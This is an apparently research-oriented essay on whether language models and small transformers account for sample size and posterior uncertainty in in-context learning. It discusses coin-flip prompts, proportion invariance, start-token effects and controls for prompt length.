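| The prompt says that groups in this forest usually behave well about 90% of the time | Chooses the smaller group | Chooses the larger group | Chooses the larger group |
| The model estimates each group's share of good acts | About 0.68 and 0.67 | No definite prediction | A clearly higher share for the larger group |

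The change to the forest's usual behaviour is the most useful, because it reverses the Bayesian choice without altering any statement about the two groups. The experimenter could also tell the model that groups in the forest usually behave well about 69% of the time, which would make the 50% baseline correct. This applies mean-matching to a choice, and a consistent preference for the larger group would then need another explanation.

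Asking for estimates would help to show whether a model avoids groups with less evidence. A model that estimates 0.68 for the larger group and 0.67 for the smaller, but nearly always chooses the larger, might be acting on the tiny difference or avoiding the smaller group. If it still chose the larger group when its estimate for the smaller one was higher, avoidance would be the better explanation. A graded question, such as how many points out of 100 the model would stake on each group, would also reveal more than a forced choice, which gives the same answer whether the difference is 0.012 or 0.4.

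### Word problems about sample size

A model can also be asked directly about the effect of sample size. The best-known question of this kind comes from Kahneman and Tversky. About 45 babies are born each day in a large hospital and about 15 in a small one, and each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of the babies are boys. Which hospital records more such days over a year? The small one does, with about 55 days against 25, because the share of boys varies more around 50% in small samples. Many people answer that the two hospitals record about the same number. Benjamin describes the underlying error as a belief that the spread of a sample average doesn't depend on the size of the sample.

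A correct answer to the hospital question is weak evidence that a language model understands how sample size affects variation. Textbooks and websites have repeated the question for decades, often with the solution, so the model may have learned the answer in training. Changing the hospitals to bakeries and the numbers to 12 and 80 makes recall less likely, but the model could still recognise the type of question and choose the smaller sample. Asking which hospital has more days with between 40% and 60% boys is a better check, because the correct answer is then the larger hospital. Even a model that passes every version might neglect sample size when judging a coin from a list of flips, with no hint in the prompt that the number of flips matters.

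## What changes when the evidence is labelled examples?

A coin prompt has one unknown, the coin's bias. A prompt of labelled examples ends with a new input, the query, for the model to label. The examples give evidence about how common each label is and which inputs go with which label. Keeping 75% of the labels positive fixes how common each label is, but every added example still gives the model more evidence about how inputs relate to labels.

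He, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning*, separate the two in a simplified task where each of two labels has its own cluster of inputs. If an ideal reasoner starts with a flat prior over the share of positive labels, the odds that the query is positive are:

```
odds = (positive examples + 1) / (negative examples + 1) × N
```

N is the ratio of the probability of the query's input under the positive label to its probability under the negative label, given the examples and any earlier knowledge. If N is 1, the input carries no information about the label, and the formula gives the same estimates as it does for a coin.

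When N isn't 1, the estimate can change a lot. Suppose the examples are car reviews and the query describes a car as "unpredictable". The reasoner knows the word mainly from film reviews, where it is often praise, so it expects the word in half of positive reviews and an eighth of negative ones. That expectation carries the weight of eight imaginary reviews of each kind. But in the prompt, the word appears in every negative review and no positive one.

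| Examples in the prompt | None | 4 | 40 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive labels | – | 3 | 30 | 300 |
| N for a review with "unpredictable" | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.17 | 0.014 |
| Probability that this review is positive | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Probability that a review without the word is positive | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The share of positive labels stays at 75% from 4 examples to 400, and the share of reviews containing the word stays the same within each label. But the estimate for the first review reverses, and the estimate for the second becomes much sharper. He et al. derive the same kind of shift for their clusters, where earlier knowledge mostly determines the result until there are enough examples to override it.

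Entropy is an even worse guide here than it was for coins. For the "unpredictable" review, it rises from 0.79 bits at 4 examples to 0.91 at 40, then falls to 0.24 at 400, because the estimate passes through 0.5 on its way down. The reasoner learns steadily throughout, but a graph of entropy would make it look as if the reasoner got confused and then worked out the answer.

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) finds that models' predictions, even when averaged over many queries, differ in most cases from the share of each label in the data. In one comparison, the average probability of "positive" was above one half unless all the examples were negative.

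### Holding the query's estimate still

One remedy is to keep N at 1 by using inputs that carry no information about the label, such as the identical leaf descriptions. Randomly labelling ordinary text is not enough, because the model can still use what it already knows. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) assigned labels at random, which breaks the link between inputs and labels within the prompt, but a model that already recognises praise can still use that knowledge to label a film review. Varied inputs also produce accidental links in short prompts. With three positive examples and one negative, any word that appears only in the negative one predicts the label perfectly.

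Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) show in *BiasICL* that models can tie a label proportion to a particular kind of input. They gave commercial models a fixed number of medical images with diagnoses and widened the gap between two groups of patients in the share of positive diagnoses. For skin lesions, the models' predictions for patients with light and dark skin came to differ by up to 30 percentage points. For chest X-rays grouped by sex, which the models were worse at identifying, the difference was closer to 10 points. An experiment with varied inputs would therefore need to fix the proportion both overall and within every group the model can recognise.

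The other remedy keeps the inputs informative but chooses the examples so that the exact posterior gives the query the same probability at every sample size. This requires an artificial task in which the experimenter can calculate that posterior. For an even split, it is enough to match every positive example on one side of the query with a negative example at the same distance on the other side. A reasoner whose prior favours neither side then gives the query a probability of 0.5 however many pairs there are. With 75% positive labels, the first factor in the formula rises from 2 to 2.8 between 4 and 40 examples, so N has to fall from 1 to 0.71 to keep the query's probability at 0.67. The experimenter also has to calculate the ideal width for that query, because examples that resemble it count for more than examples that don't.

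Jayasekera and colleagues came close to this with Qwen2.5-14B. They gave the model numbers with binary labels, one of which was more likely for larger numbers, and kept asking about the same few query numbers as they added examples. One query lay on the boundary, where both labels are equally likely. The estimated epistemic uncertainty fell at every query, including this one, while the aleatoric uncertainty at the boundary stayed high. This is the right pattern, and it is unusual in a general-purpose language model.

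The speed of the fall is harder to trust. Their estimate is a lower bound that relies on a single imagined example. For a coin, such a bound falls more than 35-fold between 3 heads in 4 flips and 30 in 40, while the true epistemic uncertainty falls about sixfold. They also didn't fix the label proportion, so the model's own estimate at the boundary may have moved as they added examples.

### Ordinary tasks, from 4 examples to 128

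*Uncertainty Unveiled* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence from ordinary tasks. It tested three models, none of them instruction-tuned, on news topics (AG News), film-review sentiment (SST-2) and multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA). The table shows the share of questions on which a model's uncertainty was clearly lower or higher with 128 examples than with 4.

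| Model | News topics | Sentiment | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91% fell, 9% rose | 92% fell, 6% rose | 81% fell, 17% rose |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 79% fell, 16% rose | 90% fell, 9% rose | 36% fell, 24% rose |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 84% fell, 13% rose | 72% fell, 2% rose | 15% fell, 73% rose |

By 8 examples, Llama's uncertainty had already fallen on 62% to 72% of questions. Harder problems needed more examples. On puzzles about the order of three objects, even 240 examples lowered Llama's uncertainty on only 62% of questions and raised it on 34%. On news topics, the average total uncertainty of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, fell steeply from 0.171 at 4 examples to 0.049 at 128.

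More examples usually make models more certain, although Qwen1.5 on multiple-choice questions is a clear exception. But Wang and colleagues sampled the examples at random and describe no control over label proportions. If the four news topics are equally common, four random examples cover all of them only 9% of the time, while 128 examples almost always do. Most of the short prompts therefore list at least one topic in the instructions without giving an example of it. Accuracy also rose along with certainty, which suggests that the models were learning which inputs go with which labels. A model that learned this well would become more certain even if it didn't track how much evidence it had seen.

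Wang and colleagues also split the uncertainty into two parts, using six different sets of examples for each question:

```
total       = entropy of the average prediction across the sets
"epistemic" = average of the entropies from the separate sets
"aleatoric" = total - "epistemic"
```

They attribute most of the decline to the "epistemic" part. The names are nearly the reverse of the usual ones, and Jayasekera and colleagues call the definitions behind this split non-standard.

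Even with the names swapped back, neither part would measure the width of the posterior. Suppose the six sets each contained 3 heads in 4 flips, in different orders. An ideal reasoner would make the same prediction from every set, so the "aleatoric" part would be zero, and it would still be zero if each set had 30 heads in 40 flips. The "epistemic" part would equal the total entropy, which would be only slightly lower with 40 flips than with 4, even though the posterior would be much narrower.

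The most useful control repeated the same 4 or 10 examples many times. Repetition did not lower Llama's "epistemic" term, whereas new examples did, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the drop. Repetition keeps the label proportion exactly fixed, but it does not increase the sample size, because copies are not independent observations.

Xu and colleagues come closest to a fixed-proportion design with real inputs. In another test, they kept the share of positive diagnoses the same in both groups, matched it to the share in the test images (25% for skin lesions), and added more examples. With no examples, GPT-4o predicted malignancy about equally often for light and dark skin. As balanced examples were added, it began to predict malignancy more often for dark skin, by roughly 10 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro began with a gap of about 20 points, which shrank modestly. Predictions can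 therefore change even when the proportion of positive labels is fixed overall and within each group. They recorded only the models' written answers, though, so the results don't show how certain the models were.

No published study appears to vary the number of independent labelled examples at an exactly fixed label proportion and also measure how certain the model is about the query. Accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring certainty. In *In-Context Fixation* (2026), Pythia-1B had 0% accuracy with both 8 and 16 misleading examples, against 65% in the control condition, so its accuracy can't show whether the extra examples made it more certain of its wrong answers.

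### Small transformers and exact answers

Researchers don't know a commercial model's prior, but they can instead train a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on artificial tasks. They then know which tasks the training data contained and how often each appeared, so they can calculate the ideal prediction.

A fixed-proportion test should fix the proportion only in the test prompts and let it vary in training, because a model can learn a proportion that never varies. He et al. trained a transformer on prompts in which exactly half the labels were positive. When they showed it only positive examples, it firmly predicted a negative label. This was sensible, because in training a run of positives meant that negatives had to follow.

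Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, trained a network with the GPT-2 architecture on number-prediction problems from two families, one linear and one non-linear. The ideal predictor has to infer both the family and the particular function from the prompt. After enough training, the network's error closely followed the ideal predictor's. Within a few examples, the network's error approached that of a predictor that knew the family from the start. According to their theory, this happens because, under suitable conditions, uncertainty about the family shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, much as the odds between two named coins do.

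The network gives only a point prediction, so this is evidence about its estimates, not about the width of its uncertainty. The posterior variance in their analysis is that of the ideal predictor. *Diffusion Transformers Are Provably Optimal In-Context Generators* (Fu, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to networks that generate samples from a predictive distribution. They find that more training can bring a network closer to the ideal distribution, but generally can't remove the uncertainty that a short prompt leaves.

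Wakayama and Suzuki also point out that adding an example can't increase the ideal posterior variance when it is averaged over randomly drawn prompts, so one recent result is puzzling.

In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) trained transformers on arithmetic with remainders. Each prompt has two hidden multipliers, a and b. Every example gives two inputs, x and y, and the remainder when ax + by is divided by a fixed number p. The transformer has to predict the remainder for a new pair of inputs. As the number of examples increased from 1 to 32, accuracy rose steadily, but the paper's measure of epistemic uncertainty first rose and then fell sharply.

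Correct inference about the multipliers would not produce that rise. If p is prime and all pairs of multipliers are possible, there are p² candidate pairs at first. One informative example leaves p of them, and a second usually leaves only one. Examples can only rule candidates out, so a reasoner who began with all pairs equally likely could never become less certain about the pair.

Qchohi and Rossi suggest that the rise reflects the model's initial uncertainty about the task. They argue that it isn't an artefact of the estimator, because two methods of approximating the uncertainty both produced it. That makes it less likely that a flaw in one method caused the rise. But both methods measure how much predictions differ between versions of the network with slightly different weights, which is uncertainty about the network rather than about a and b.

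Disagreement between versions of the network can rise even as each version becomes less uncertain. After one example, two versions might both spread their predictions evenly over every remainder. They agree completely, so the measure is zero, although both are very uncertain. After three examples, one version might put 90% on a remainder of 5 and the other 90% on 12, which makes the measure high. After 32 examples, both might put nearly everything on 5, bringing the measure back close to zero.

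Other results from the experiment fit this explanation. The original examples contain no noise, so all of an ideal reasoner's uncertainty would be epistemic. But the researchers' "aleatoric" term started high and fell as the number of examples grew, as it would if it included each network's uncertainty about the multipliers. The term also rose when the researchers replaced some of the example answers with random numbers, even though the query's answer still depended only on the multipliers.

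The early rise therefore probably reflects a real increase in disagreement between networks, but is a misleading measure of how much the prompt has taught them. To check, the researchers could calculate the exact distribution of possible answers for each prompt and compare the networks' average prediction with it. If that prediction sharpened at the right rate while the disagreement rose, the networks would be learning about the multipliers correctly.

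## Can a transformer distinguish 3 out of 4 from 30 out of 40?

Transformers gather information from different parts of a prompt by averaging, and an average doesn't depend on how many things went into it. A transformer that could only average couldn't tell 3 heads in 4 flips from 30 in 40. Real transformers can, but mostly by using signals that also change with the length of the prompt.

The averaging happens in attention. At each layer, the network gives every token a list of numbers called its value. To update a token, it scores how relevant each of the tokens it can draw on is, and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. It then takes the weighted average of their values. Suppose a prompt contains only flips, each heads has the value +1 and each tails −1. With equal weights, the averages are:

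```
3 heads in 4:    (3 - 1) / 4    = 0.5
30 heads in 40:  (30 - 10) / 40 = 0.5
```

Unequal weights don't help if they depend only on the outcome. If heads is coded as 1 and tails as −1, and each heads gets twice the weight of each tails, both averages become 5/7.

More layers don't help either. After the first layer, the heads tokens are still identical to one another, as are the tails tokens, and there are still three heads for every tails, so the second layer has the same problem as the first. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, state this as a general result called proportion invariance. If each symbol makes up the same share of one input as of the other, the transformer produces exactly the same output for both.

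The result holds under three conditions: the network gets no information about token positions, every input token can attend to every other, and attention takes a true average, with weights that add up to one. Under these conditions, Pérez and colleagues show that a transformer can't determine whether a string contains an even number of a's, but it can determine whether there are more a's than b's. Given a series of coin flips, such a network could detect which side came up more often, but not how many more times. It could therefore pick the more likely of two coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.4, but it couldn't calculate how likely that choice was to be right.

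Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) give a shorter argument for the same limitation in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*. Writing any sequence out twice doubles every count, but a layer without position information gives the same output, because duplicating everything leaves an average unchanged. They add that this does not prevent the layer from calculating proportions.

A network like this could still look perfectly Bayesian if every test had the same number of flips as its training prompts. Trained only on series of 40 flips from coins with evenly spread biases, it could learn to give the correct answer, 0.738, when 75% are heads. But it would then treat every series as if it had 40 flips, so it would also answer 0.738 after 3 heads in 4, where the correct answer is 0.667, and after 300 in 400.

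*Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a transformer trained on a more complicated estimation problem. At the training length, the network's estimates nearly matched the exact Bayesian ones. At other lengths, they resembled estimates from the fractional posteriors described earlier, which raise the likelihood to some power α. A test at a single sample size would have missed this difference.

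### What gives the sample size away

Language models do not meet the first two conditions for proportion invariance. Most of them receive position information, and the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

The simplest position signal adds a different list of numbers to a token for each position in the prompt, so the last token's position indicates the prompt's length. Pérez and colleagues prove that transformers with position signals and unlimited numerical precision can carry out any computation, so the architecture does not rule out counting flips in principle.

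Many current models instead use relative signals, which change the attention scores according to the distance between two tokens. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers need glasses!* that these signals carry no absolute position, which makes it harder for a model to take length into account. Relative signals could also cause discounting. If a flip's score fell by 0.1 with each step back, its weight would shrink by about 10% per step, and the weights in a long series would add up to only about ten times the newest flip's. The discount factors that Gupta and colleagues fitted follow the same pattern, though nobody has shown that relative signals caused it.

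The causal mask provides information about length even without position signals. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) explains why this takes at least two layers. In the first layer, the last token averages over the whole sequence and gets the same result in any order. But each earlier token averages over a different portion of the sequence, and the second layer can use those differences.

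For example, suppose both layers take plain averages. The first layer turns the flips into running averages, and the last token in the second layer averages those:

| Flips | Running averages in layer 1 | Last token in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| heads, tails | 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| heads, tails, heads, tails | 1, 0, 0.33, 0 | 0.33 |
| tails, heads | −1, 0 | −0.50 |

Doubling the sample now changes the output, but reversing the order of the two flips changes it far more, and order shouldn't affect the output at all if the flips are exchangeable. Even with the mask, the network can't distinguish 4 flips from 40 when every flip is heads, because all the running averages are 1 in both cases.

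Barbero and colleagues see this sensitivity to order as a serious obstacle to learning to count. The network has to learn from examples that order doesn't matter, and the number of possible orders grows fast with the number of flips. There are 4 ways to arrange 3 heads in 4 flips and about 848 million ways to arrange 30 heads in 40 flips.

### How one extra token can produce the right estimate

Many models put a special token at the start of every prompt. Suppose this start token has the value 0 and gets the same weight as each flip. The averages become:

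```
3 heads in 4:    (3 - 1 + 0) / 5    = 2/5   = 0.40
30 heads in 40:  (30 - 10 + 0) / 41 = 20/41 = 0.49
```

This doesn't contradict the proportion-invariance result, because the start token makes up a fifth of one input and a 41st of the other, so the two inputs don't contain the same proportions of tokens. Other fixed text in the coin prompts shown earlier, such as "Next flip:", could have the same effect.

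On a scale from −1 (certain tails) to +1 (certain heads), an average of 0.40 corresponds to a 0.70 probability of heads, and an average of 20/41 to 0.744. These are exactly the posterior means under a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, because the start token acts as one imaginary flip split evenly between heads and tails.

Other priors need only small changes to the start token, whose value sets the prior mean and whose weight sets how many flips the prior is worth. Giving it twice the weight of a flip produces the flat prior's estimates, 0.667 for 3 out of 4 and 0.738 for 30 out of 40. Giving it four times the weight of a flip and a value of 0.5 produces the Beta(3, 1) prior's estimate, which is 0.75 for both samples.

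This network would also respond correctly to new evidence. One more tails would lower its probability of heads by 0.117 after 3 heads in 4, but by only 0.018 after 30 in 40. Any sample paths it generated would have the right spread. It would pass these tests using a single average, with no separate representation of its uncertainty. The tests can therefore show that a model accounts for sample size when predicting, but not that it has such a representation to use when asked for a 90% interval.

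The information needed for that interval is still available, because the start token receives 1/5 of the attention for the small sample and 1/41 for the large one. Later layers can use this share if the start token carries a tag, an extra number that is 1 for that token and 0 for all others, because the average of the tags equals the share.

Yehudai and colleagues use the same trick in one of their designs for a counting transformer. To count how often the last token has appeared, the network attends only to copies of that token. If there are c copies, including the last token, each gets 1/c of the attention. A tag on the last token makes this value available to the small feed-forward network after attention, and that network has to convert 1/c into c.

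That last step gets harder as the counts grow, because the shares for counts of 4 and 5 differ by 0.05, but those for 40 and 41 differ by only 0.0006. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the width of the feed-forward network must grow in proportion to the length of the longest sequence it must handle. They also found that small transformers trained to count in sequences of 50 tokens failed on longer ones.

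Estimating the width of a posterior is easier than counting, however, because it doesn't require turning the share back into a number. For the Beta(1/2, 1/2) example, with m for the posterior mean and s for the start token's share:

```
Posterior variance = m(1 - m) × s / (1 + s)
```

When the share is small, the variance is nearly proportional to it. A transformer that can't count to 41 might therefore still estimate fairly well how uncertain it should be after 40 flips.

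Choosing between two named coins is harder on this account. The log-odds depend on the surplus of heads, which the network would get by dividing its average by the share. For 3 out of 4 this gives 0.4 ÷ (1/5) = 2, and for 30 out of 40 it gives (20/41) ÷ (1/41) = 20. Unlike the average, the surplus can grow without limit. Barbero and colleagues identify this as the general problem with counting in transformers, since the network's normalisation steps make it hard to represent quantities that grow with length. A rough value would usually be enough here, because the probability is close to 1 for any large surplus.

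### Long sequences become hard to tell apart

Barbero and colleagues also prove a result they call representational collapse. A transformer predicts the next token from the final layer's representation of the last token, which is a list of numbers. The proof compares this representation for a sequence and for the same sequence with its last token repeated once. As the sequences get longer, the two representations become arbitrarily close. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so beyond some length the model can't respond differently to the two sequences.

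The proof assumes that token representations stay within fixed bounds and that position information fades to zero with distance. If position information doesn't fade to zero, the two representations may remain different.

In Gemma 7B, the difference between the representations of two strings of ones, one a digit longer than the other, was close to the limit of numerical precision at about 50 digits. When the digits varied, the difference kept shrinking, but more slowly. In a test where the model had to copy a long string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart. Coin prompts usually mix heads and tails and separate them with commas, so their representations should stay distinguishable at greater lengths than those of unbroken strings of ones, though Barbero and colleagues did not test such prompts.

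The result concerns sequences that differ by a single token, so it doesn't mean that a model can't distinguish 30 heads in 40 from 300 in 400. Some convergence is also correct, because each additional flip should change the prediction less as the sequence grows. Under a flat prior, one more heads should raise the probability of heads by 0.006 after 30 in 40 and by 0.0006 after 300 in 400. The collapse is an error only when rounding removes a difference that should still affect the answer.

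Tests that add one contradicting flip to a long series are the most vulnerable to low numerical precision, and rounding of the model's output can be enough to spoil them. In bfloat16, a common low-precision format, a token's score between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125. One step moves a probability of 0.75 by about 0.023, but one more tails after 30 heads in 40 flips should lower it by only 0.017. An experimenter can run the model at higher precision, which reduces rounding both inside the model and in its output, or add more contradicting flips. After 300 heads in 400 flips, one tails lowers the ideal estimate by only 0.002, but 16 lower it by 0.029.

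### Looking for uncertainty inside trained networks

A transformer could represent its uncertainty, but trained ones don't necessarily do so. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) looked for such representations in small transformers trained on tasks whose exact posterior can be calculated.

In one task, the network sees a random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one pair at a time. A new input could go with any output that hasn't yet appeared, so the entropy of the correct prediction falls from 4.3 bits at the start to 1 bit when two outputs remain. The entropy of the network's predictions was within 0.003 bits of this on average. When plotted, the outputs of its attention lay along a smooth curve, ordered by the exact entropy. A linear probe could also predict the entropy from the activations, and the probe's predictions improved from layer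 to layer, mostly because of the feed-forward networks.

For new inputs, however, the entropy at the kth pair is log2(21 − k), so it depends only on k. The network also received absolute position signals. A curve ordered by position would look the same as one ordered by entropy, and the probe has the position problem described earlier.

The network's predictions can't come from position alone, because they have to depend on which outputs have already appeared. Agarwal and colleagues report that the network's entropy dropped to nearly zero when an input was repeated, as it should at any position. It is still unclear whether the curve itself represents uncertainty or progress through the sequence.

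Another of their tasks avoids this problem. The network has to track a process that moves at random among five hidden states, given the rules of the process and a series of symbols that hint at the current state. The correct entropy depends on the particular symbols, and the network matched it to within 0.0001 bits on average at the training length of 20 steps. At 50 steps, the average error was still only 0.03 bits. This is strong evidence that a transformer can work out uncertainty from what a sequence contains. But the hidden state keeps changing, so uncertainty about it doesn't shrink steadily with more observations, unlike uncertainty about a coin's bias.

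Their regression task does involve fixed unknown quantities, and the network's predictions came close to the exact ones. But every prompt contained six examples, so the experiment couldn't show whether uncertainty decreases as the sample grows.

In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), the same researchers turned to general-purpose language models. Their prompts contained 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 labelled words, such as "happy is positive", followed by a word to label. They calculated an exact posterior over the share of positive words, starting from a flat prior. For each model, they then found the direction in which its final-layer activations varied most between prompts, and compared each prompt's place along that direction with the entropy of the posterior and with the number of examples:

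| Model | Correlation with entropy (ignoring sign) | Correlation with number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Phi-2 | about 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Pythia-410M | about 0.70 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.03 | −0.01 |

Four of the five models have a direction that tracks the exact entropy fairly well. The exception is DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses the information that attention uses. In Qwen and Pythia, the direction correlates even more strongly with the number of examples, though the two columns may not be strictly comparable because the second uses averages. More examples also made the prompts longer, so these correlations alone can't separate the effect of uncertainty from that of length.

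In a control experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels among the words in a prompt, which left its length unchanged. The models then showed little or no movement along the direction as examples were added, so length alone can't explain the original movement.

But the control also raises doubts about the Bayesian interpretation. The researchers treat shuffled labels as providing no evidence, so that the posterior should stay at the prior. In the formula they give, however, the posterior depends only on how many labels are positive and how many are negative:

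```
P(label is "positive") = 0.9θ + 0.1(1 - θ)
```

Here θ is the share of positive words. Shuffling the labels changes neither count, so by this formula it doesn't change the posterior. If the direction represented that posterior's entropy, shuffling should have made no difference. The models may have responded to labels that contradicted the words' meanings, such as "happy is negative". Replacing the words with random tokens, which have no sentiment to contradict, preserved the movement, which fits this explanation.

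The researchers also tested whether Pythia-410M uses the direction by removing it from the activations, first at one layer and then at five layers at once. This destroyed the link between the direction and entropy but did not damage the model's predictions as much. They conclude that the direction is a readout of uncertainty that the model represents in a more distributed way. It might also be a by-product that the model doesn't use.

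### The same signals measure length

A model that is more certain after 40 flips than after 4 might be responding to the length of the prompt, even if the start token's share of attention falls from 1/5 to 1/41. If the model attends to every token equally, adding 36 irrelevant words to the 4-flip prompt also reduces the share to 1/41. If those words have a value of 0, the probability of heads would fall from 0.70 to 0.52, but an experimenter relying on the share would conclude that the model had seen 40 flips.

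A model that attended only to the start token and the flips would ignore the added words, so its share would depend on the number of flips. But on the original prompts, which have 4 or 40 flips and no added text, the two models would behave identically. Even the more selective model would count a copied flip as a new one, because its average treats a repeated report the same as an independent observation.

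## How can the number of examples be separated from prompt length and position?

Going from 4 flips to 120 at the same proportion gives a model more evidence, but it also lengthens the prompt and moves the first flip further from the question. Most of the flips then lie in the middle of the series. The model also has more chances to find the latest few flips earlier in the series and copy whatever came next.

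The table shows how fast these grow, assuming two tokens per flip, one for the outcome and one for the comma. The last row gives the average for random series from a coin with a 75% chance of heads.

| | 4 flips | 12 flips | 40 flips | 120 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens from the first flip to the question | 8 | 24 | 80 | 240 |
| Flips outside the first five and the last five | 0 | 2 | 30 | 110 |
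| Earlier appearances of the last four flips | 0 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 18 |

Any of these could make a model look more certain, or less, even if it doesn't track how much evidence it has.

### Does length matter by itself?

Researchers test the effect of length by padding prompts with irrelevant text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted essays between the facts of a problem and the question about them. They also asked the models to recite each problem, to check that they could still find it. Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24%. In the task most like a coin test, the models had to add three variables from a list of 50. Llama's accuracy started at 96% and dropped by 59% with about 7,000 tokens of padding. Padding with blank spaces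 also lowered accuracy, though the effect varied by model and task. GPT-4o still added the variables perfectly with 30,000 spaces in the prompt.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, reports nearly the opposite for simple retrieval. The model had to find one sentence giving the "secret code" of something, such as a river. With neutral filler around that sentence, four of five small models stayed 97% to 100% accurate up to 4,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did about as well at 32,000. When the filler consisted of similar sentences about secret codes, Qwen's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above. Sentences that gave a different code for the same river caused most of the drop.

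The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. With a lot of padding, models still seem able to look up one sentence but may fail to combine several facts. Judging a coin requires combining all the flips, so it is more like adding up variables. But 120 flips take only about 240 tokens, far less than the padding that hurt performance. Neither study measured how certain a model was about an unknown quantity, so an experimenter can't use them to correct for length and has to test its effect directly.

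Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured one kind of uncertainty, how much separately trained models disagree about the next token. Using passages from 77 books, they kept the tokens to predict the same and varied how much of the preceding text the models could see. Disagreement fell substantially over roughly the first 16 tokens and changed little after that. For three pairs of Qwen models, each doubling of the context lowered it by only 1.1 to 1.9 thousandths of a nat per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For Pythia-160M the change was too small to distinguish from zero, and for one group of 1.28-billion-parameter models disagreement rose by 3.9 thousandths per doubling.

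So a longer prompt does not necessarily make models agree more. But the added context was real text from the same book, so information and length grew together. A flat line could mean that neither affects disagreement much, or that extra information reduced it while length increased it. Disagreement is also a different quantity from posterior width, as it was for the small transformers trained on arithmetic. Repeating the experiment with the earlier book text replaced by filler would at least isolate the effect of length on disagreement.

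### Distance and the middle of the series

Padding between the facts and the question increases both the prompt's length and the distance between them. Du and colleagues tried to separate the two by placing all the relevant facts immediately before the question. Performance dropped by a similar amount, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

How far back an example appears in the prompt may matter. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tests how well models continue a sequence of random tokens when it appears a second time. Ordinary transformers did worse as the first appearance moved further back. But the distance increased only because the sequence got longer, so the models also had more tokens to search through.

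Du and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models use information near the middle of a prompt least well. The letter-counting experiment described earlier found a similar pattern, with most of the influence at the end of the sequence and a little at the beginning. A model that used only the first five and last five flips would use all four flips in the shortest prompt and ten in every longer one. Its certainty would rise and then level off, much like that of a model with a discount factor of 0.9. To tell the two models apart, the experimenter can change the first few flips of a 40-flip series, which would affect the model that uses both ends but hardly affect the one that discounts old flips.

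### When a series starts to look like a pattern

A sequence of 39 coin flips that keeps repeating heads, tails, tails is probably not random. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, gave GPT-3.5 models sequences of this kind and varied the number of repetitions. After a few repetitions, the models continued with flips that looked random, but after more they switched sharply to repeating the pattern. When asked whether a sequence came from a random process, they also switched sharply from confidently answering "random" to confidently answering "non-random" as the repetitions increased.

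If a prompt repeats the same block of three heads and one tails ten times, it is sensible for a model to continue the pattern. Only four of the hundreds of millions of ways to order 30 heads and 10 tails repeat a block this way, so even a reasoner who has been told that the flips are independent should start to doubt it after seeing one. An experimenter should therefore shuffle the flips and discard any series with an obvious pattern.

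But shuffling does not remove partial matches. Many language models contain induction heads, which search the prompt for an earlier match to the latest tokens and copy what followed. A model that matched the last four flips of a 40-flip series would base its prediction on about six earlier places where the same four flips appeared. On average, three-quarters of the flips that followed those matches would be heads, so the model's mean estimate would look correct. Its predictions should be identical for every shuffle of the same 40 flips, but they would vary by roughly 0.2.

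Matching and counting may use the same mechanism. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) finds that small transformers with a start token can combine induction with pseudocounts, which are imaginary observations like those in a Beta prior. In the simplest setting tested, this combination gave the Bayes-optimal prediction. For a coin, the main question is then how many preceding flips the model matches. Matching none means counting every flip, which is correct for independent flips, while matching the last four discards most of the evidence.

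### Padding with neutral text

The most direct control is to add filler to the short prompts until they are as long as the long ones. The position of the filler determines what else it equalises:

| Position of the filler | What it equalises | What it leaves different or disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first flip | Total length | The first flip is still closer to the question in a short series |
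| Between the last flip and the question | Total length and the first flip's distance from the question | The last flip is now far from the question too |
| Between the flips | Total length and the distances of both the first and last flips | The flips no longer form an ordinary list |

Testing filler in one position is not enough, but similar results across all three positions would be reassuring. If a model's certainty depends on total length, filler in any of the three positions should change it. If it depends on distance, filler before the first flip should have no effect.

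The filler also has to be neutral, which is hard to judge. Liu gave Qwen2.5-1.5B multiple-choice questions with about 4,000 tokens of padding. Accuracy was 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with ordinary neutral text and 36.0% with blank spaces. Blank spaces may have been so harmful because training data rarely contains thousands of them in a row. Random numbers would be a poor choice for a coin test that records flips as ones and zeros, and a repeated sentence might encourage a model to repeat flips. Using several kinds of filler and checking that they give the same result is safer than relying on one.

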